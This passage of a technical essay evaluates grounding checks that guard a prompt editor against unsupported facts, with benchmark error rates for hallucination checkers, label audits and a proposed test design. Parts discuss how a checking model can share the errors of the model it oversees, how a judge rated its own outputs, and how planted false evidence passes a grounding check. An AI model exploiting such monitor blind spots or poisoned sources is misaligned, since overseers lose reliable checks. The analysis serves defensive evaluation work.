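GRACE's way of making examples would suit a prompt editor that retrieves evidence. For the ferry question, one example would include the right timetable, and the correct output would be the fact about Sunday sailings. A second example would replace that timetable with one for another route, and the correct output would be NONE. Unlike the Fact-Adder in POaaS, an editor trained this way would have the evidence that determines the right output, both in training and in use.

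## How far can a grounding check be trusted?

Even a well-trained editor will draft some unsupported facts, so the result depends on how many the guard catches. Shim and colleagues don't report how often the guard in POaaS misses unsupported facts or rejects supported ones. The best available figures come from a related task, in which checkers judge whether retrieved documents support a model's answer.

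### Misses and false rejections on recent benchmarks

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared checkers on several benchmarks, including their own, TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers to questions that came with reference text, some of it 94,000 characters long. An answer counts as unfaithful if it has even one sentence that the reference text contradicts or does not mention. The two error rates below are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

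| Benchmark | Checker | Misses | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 18% | 29% |
| TRIVIA+ | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 23% | 30% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 14% | 21% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 30% | 9% |
| HaluEval, questions only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 13% | 24% |
| HaluEval, questions only | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.7% | 0.1% |

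The near-perfect result on HaluEval is misleading. GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers in that set on request, and they differ from ordinary errors in ways that a fine-tuned model can learn. The errors in the other two sets arose naturally. A designer who tests a guard by planting invented facts will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

The checkers in the table are models from 2023 and 2024. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 1,738 claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumors on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. The models labeled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. Given the relevant part of the source page, GPT-5.1 chose the right label for 74% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for 75%. Stronger models now exist, but these two are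 recent enough to suggest that the problem is not solved.

The other text in a checker's input can affect its verdict as much as the evidence does. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the chatbot's full answer, the share of claims that an open model called LLM-jp-4 labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. The other three open models developed the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less. A guard built on a small model should therefore be given one claim and its evidence, not the whole edited prompt.

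### Subject, length and subtle errors

A checker's average score can hide large differences between subjects. HalluGuard, the small checker that Bergeron and colleagues trained, had a balanced accuracy (where 50% is chance) of 89.3% on a set of reasoning steps (REVEAL) but 60.0% on answers to specialists' questions (ExpertQA). Much larger models showed a similar gap, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 89.1% on REVEAL and 60.9% on ExpertQA.

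Some of that difficulty comes from wrong labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They used language models to find 344 examples where a well-argued verdict contradicted the official label, then read each one themselves. They judged 117 (6.7% of the full set) mislabeled and 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. HalluGuard performed worst on two of the benchmarks, ExpertQA and a set of news summaries called AggreFact-CNN. After the team corrected errors and removed ambiguous cases, the number of claims labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 in their ExpertQA sample and from 47 to 21 in AggreFact-CNN.

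The match is partly a result of the audit's design, since the audit covered only labels that models disagreed with. It would therefore have missed any wrong label that the models agreed with. The corrections still changed the ranking of the nine checkers, with MiniCheck, a specialized model with 7 billion parameters, dropping from second place to fifth.

Many of the ambiguous cases depend on what counts as support. In one, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. A prompt editor would face the same problem if the ferry booking contained "NPT–GUL" and the draft contained "Northport to Gull Island". The designer has to decide whether the guard may use outside knowledge to connect the two.

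Long evidence makes checking harder. On TRIVIA+, the prompted checker's F1 score fell from 0.71 with less than 1,000 characters of reference text to 0.62 with more than 5,000. The fine-tuned checker's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. F1 also depends on how common errors are, so part of each drop may reflect a different mix of answers. But Niwa and colleagues kept the claims the same, and all six of their models did worse with a long extract from the page than with only the passage that settled the claim. The open models mostly did even worse when they also had to choose among up to ten pages. A guard should do better if the editor passes it the exact passage used for the draft.

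Errors that stay close to the evidence are easy to overlook, even for people. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a revised version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had found no error at all. The revision marks 3,540 additional passages:

| Type of error | Share of new passages | What it might look like in the ferry example |
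|---|---|---|
| Generalizes beyond the evidence | 39% | "There are no Sunday sailings", from a winter timetable |
| Gets a number or a logical step wrong | 25% | "Three sailings a day", when the page lists four |
| States an inference as a fact | 18% | "The route is unpopular on Sundays" |
| Adds the model's own knowledge | 8% | "The crossing takes 40 minutes" |

Under the original labels, a checker that missed these passages lost nothing, so published scores on RAGTruth may be too high.

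A checker can also score well without closely comparing the text with its source. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and errors are much more common in data-to-text generation than in the other two. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that superficial features of the data may therefore correlate with the error label. A checker could learn to recognize the task instead of the error, which would not help in a prompt editor.

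### What the error rates mean for 1,000 facts

The effect of a guard depends on how many of the drafted facts are unsupported. Suppose an editor drafts 1,000 facts, and its guard rejects 80% of the unsupported ones and 10% of the supported ones. These figures are illustrative, but fairly close to some of the benchmark results.

If 10% of 1,000 drafted facts are unsupported, the guard rejects 80 of those 100 and passes the other 20. It also rejects 90 of the 900 supported facts and passes 810. So 20 of the 830 facts that pass are unsupported, and 90 of the 170 that it rejects are supported.

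| Unsupported drafts | Unsupported facts that pass | Supported facts rejected | Unsupported share of what passes | Supported share of what the guard rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 97 | 0.7% | 80% |
| 10% | 20 | 90 | 2.4% | 53% |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | 12.9% | 16% |

The same guard can therefore look strict or lax depending on the editor. Most of the facts it deletes from a careful editor's output are supported, while about one in eight of the facts it passes from a careless editor's output is unsupported.

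Whether this guard is worth having depends on how many of the drafts are unsupported and how much harm those do. Suppose that each supported fact improves the answer by 1 and each unsupported one worsens it by 4, as in the earlier threshold example. If 10% are unsupported, the guard raises the total value of the 1,000 drafts from 500 to 730. If 3% are unsupported, the total is 850 without the guard and 849 with it. Below about 3%, the guard would do more harm than good. If each unsupported fact worsened the answer by only 1, the break-even point would be about 11%.

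The judge found unsupported additions in 2.6% of WeFair-2B's rewrites of queries that needed rewriting. An editor with so few unsupported additions would need a guard that makes fewer false rejections. The calculation assumes that every supported fact helps, but many add little, so losing them does less harm than it suggests.

Results from real checkers follow the same pattern. About 7.8% of the RAGTruth claims that HalluGuard checked were unsupported. Only 2.0% of the claims it passed were unsupported, but most of the claims it flagged were grounded. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) includes a human audit of 300 claims that an automatic checker had labeled using web evidence. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

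### Could the guard share the editor's errors?

A guard may accept a fact that another model invented if both models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when both models were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

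Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually test a checker on text from other models. In the example with 10% unsupported drafts, if the guard caught 80% of other models' unsupported drafts but only half of its own editor's, 5.8% of the drafts that pass would be unsupported instead of 2.4%.

Using a different kind of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialized "decision models" at scoring work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, although different companies had built the models. Some of these may not be errors, since the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Asking one model several times doesn't solve this either, since four votes from the same reward model did not make its approvals more reliable in WeFair's training.

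A grounding check could also read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests this with 15 open models that judged the same claims. Errors in the internal readings were at least as correlated across models as errors in the written verdicts, and harder to detect.

False information that the editor and the guard both learned in training should matter less in a grounding check than in a quiz, because the guard can check the source. If both models learned that the ferry runs on Sundays when it doesn't, the guard can still read the timetable. Both could still misread the source in the same way, for example by overlooking the words "in winter". The study of 15 models also used fixed claims, and it notes that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing. Using a program to match names and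 dates adds a check that fails in different ways from a language model.

Training data can also pass one model's errors to another. Llama-3.3-70B generated the claims used to train HalluGuard, then helped filter the examples. If it misclassified one of its own claims as supported by a document, the example could have passed its check. Bergeron and colleagues reduced this risk by also requiring agreement from a Qwen model and a Mistral model. They tested HalluGuard against human labels, so its scores do not depend on Llama's judgment.

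### Checking memory against memory

Without retrieved evidence, a guard can only compare the draft with the information stored in its own model. Niwa and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| What the model had | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
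| The claim only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The weakest open model, when given the right passage, beat the best commercial model working from memory. The open models have 8 to 12 billion parameters, so they are at least as large as the Llama models in POaaS. If the POaaS guard has no outside text to check, its accuracy may be closer to that of models working from memory than to that of models given the right passage.

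A check from memory is still better than guessing, and it needs no search. It might be enough for stable, well-known facts, such as Marie Curie's profession. For a timetable or a user's booking, the model's memory contains nothing relevant, so an editor without evidence should output NONE.

### Wrong, outdated or planted evidence

A grounding guard will pass a false fact if the evidence states it. Outdated evidence is probably the most common cause. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, had answers that could change over time. Adding the date to the checker's prompt significantly changed the scores of only three of the six models, and not always for the better.

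Someone can also plant false text where an editor is likely to find it. Checking the draft more carefully against that text does not help, because the text supports the false claim.

The best defense is to control which sources count as evidence. Before searching, Niwa and colleagues compiled a list of 1,397 web domains belonging to public bodies, registered organizations, newspapers, publicly traded companies and sites that Wikipedia's editors had repeatedly accepted as references. They left out blogs and other sites without clear editorial responsibility. A list like this keeps out most anonymous material, but it works by domain, so it admits old pages along with current ones from the same site. The ferry operator's website would pass even if its timetable were out of date.

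A list of domains also cannot cover a user's own files and messages, some of which other people wrote. The editor could, for example, treat a booking confirmation differently from an unexpected email. It can also state the source and date in the fact itself. "The operator's timetable, updated on 3 March, lists no Sunday sailings" remains true even if the operator has since added a Sunday sailing.

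### Supported but unwanted

Even a perfect grounding check would let through useless facts and intent drift, which was the more common error in WeFair's comparison.

Grounding checks can also be least accurate on the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the question. Niwa and colleagues had people mark whether each claim answered the question directly, gave supplementary information or was irrelevant. If someone asks whether a ferry sails tomorrow, for example, the sailing is the direct answer and the year the ferry company was founded is supplementary. All six models checked direct answers less accurately than supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 correctly checked 67% of the direct answers, 77% of the supplementary claims and 80% of the irrelevant ones.

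Adding a second check for relevance would introduce more false rejections. In the human audit of 300 claims, annotators confirmed 99% of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. If a grounding check and a relevance check each wrongly rejected 10% of good facts, and their errors were independent, the editor would lose 19% of good facts. Some drift would also remain, because a relevance check cannot determine what the user wants.

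### How good is the evidence on WeFair's judge?

WeFair's rates of unsupported additions depend on a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Ren and colleagues report 96.6% agreement between the judge and human reviewers on 500 of Gemini-3.1-Pro's responses. At Gemini's reported rate, at most about four of those responses would contain an unsupported addition.

A judge that missed all four additions but was right about everything else would still have agreed with the reviewers 99% of the time. Even if the judge had caught all four, it might still miss half of such additions in general, since a judge that misses half would catch all four one time in 16.

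Ren and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

The kappa of 0.919 between the reviewers and the judge implies a chance agreement of about 58%, which is what a yes-or-no verdict would produce if about 70% of the answers went one way. If they had been judging whether each response contained an unsupported addition, chance agreement would have been about 98%. They were therefore probably judging something broader, such as whether each response was correct overall.

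The judge was not fully independent either. An earlier model from the same family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, helped decide which training examples had enough support in the user's context. The test set went through the same filtering. If both DeepSeek models wrongly accept a certain kind of addition, WeFair could learn to make it, the test set could include it as correct, and the judge could approve it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the rewriters in the comparison, so it judged its own rewrites.

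Some of these objections have good answers. Two models from other developers also voted on each mined rewrite, and people reviewed the test set. The live trial, in which users rephrased their searches less often, did not depend on the judge. But it measured whether users found what they wanted, not how often the rewriter added unsupported content. The exact rates are much less certain than the large gap between WeFair-2B (2.43%) and WeWrite-2B (6.39%), which is probably real because the judge would have to treat the two very differently to create it.

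A grounding check can score too high when the judge used to test it makes similar mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a prompted checker had an F1 of 0.93 against labels produced by a language model, but only 0.69 against human labels. The model's labels were only 75% accurate, and the checker tended to make the same mistakes. Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge an extreme case in their résumé rewriter, where the guard and the test used the same detection code and so always gave the same result.

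### What a sound test would report

A test of a grounding guard should use facts that the editor itself drafted from ordinary prompts, collected before the guard removes any. People should then compare each fact with the evidence without seeing the guard's verdict. Testers should report four results together, because a guard can do well on any one of them and still be useless.

| Result | What to measure | How it can mislead alone |
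|---|---|---|
| Misses | Share of unsupported drafts that the guard passes | A guard that rejects everything has none |
| False rejections | Share of supported drafts that the guard blocks | A guard that passes everything has none |
| Abstention rate | Share of prompts to which the editor adds nothing, and how many of those had a useful, supported fact available | A high rate may mean good judgment or excessive caution |
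| Final answers | Accuracy with the original prompt, with the unguarded edit and with the guarded edit | The target model may ignore a false fact, or already know a true one |

A fourth version that deletes the same share of facts at random would be useful for evaluating the final answers. If the real guard does no better than random deletion, any improvement comes from adding fewer facts, not from choosing the right ones.

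The test needs enough unsupported drafts to measure misses. With 100 of them, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Finding 100 means checking about 1,000 drafts if 10% are unsupported, or more than 3,000 if 3% are. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. At that price, the checking would cost roughly $7,500 to $25,000.

Using one annotator per fact would be cheaper but could make the result unreliable. Individual annotators on TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, partly because the reference texts were so long. If 2.4% of the facts a guard passes were unsupported, an annotator with that accuracy would mark about 24% as unsupported, nearly all of them by mistake. Even when two annotators agreed, they were right only 89% of the time, which is still too low to measure a rate of 2.4%. A prompt editor's facts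 are short and should be easier to check, but the test should still measure its annotators' accuracy.
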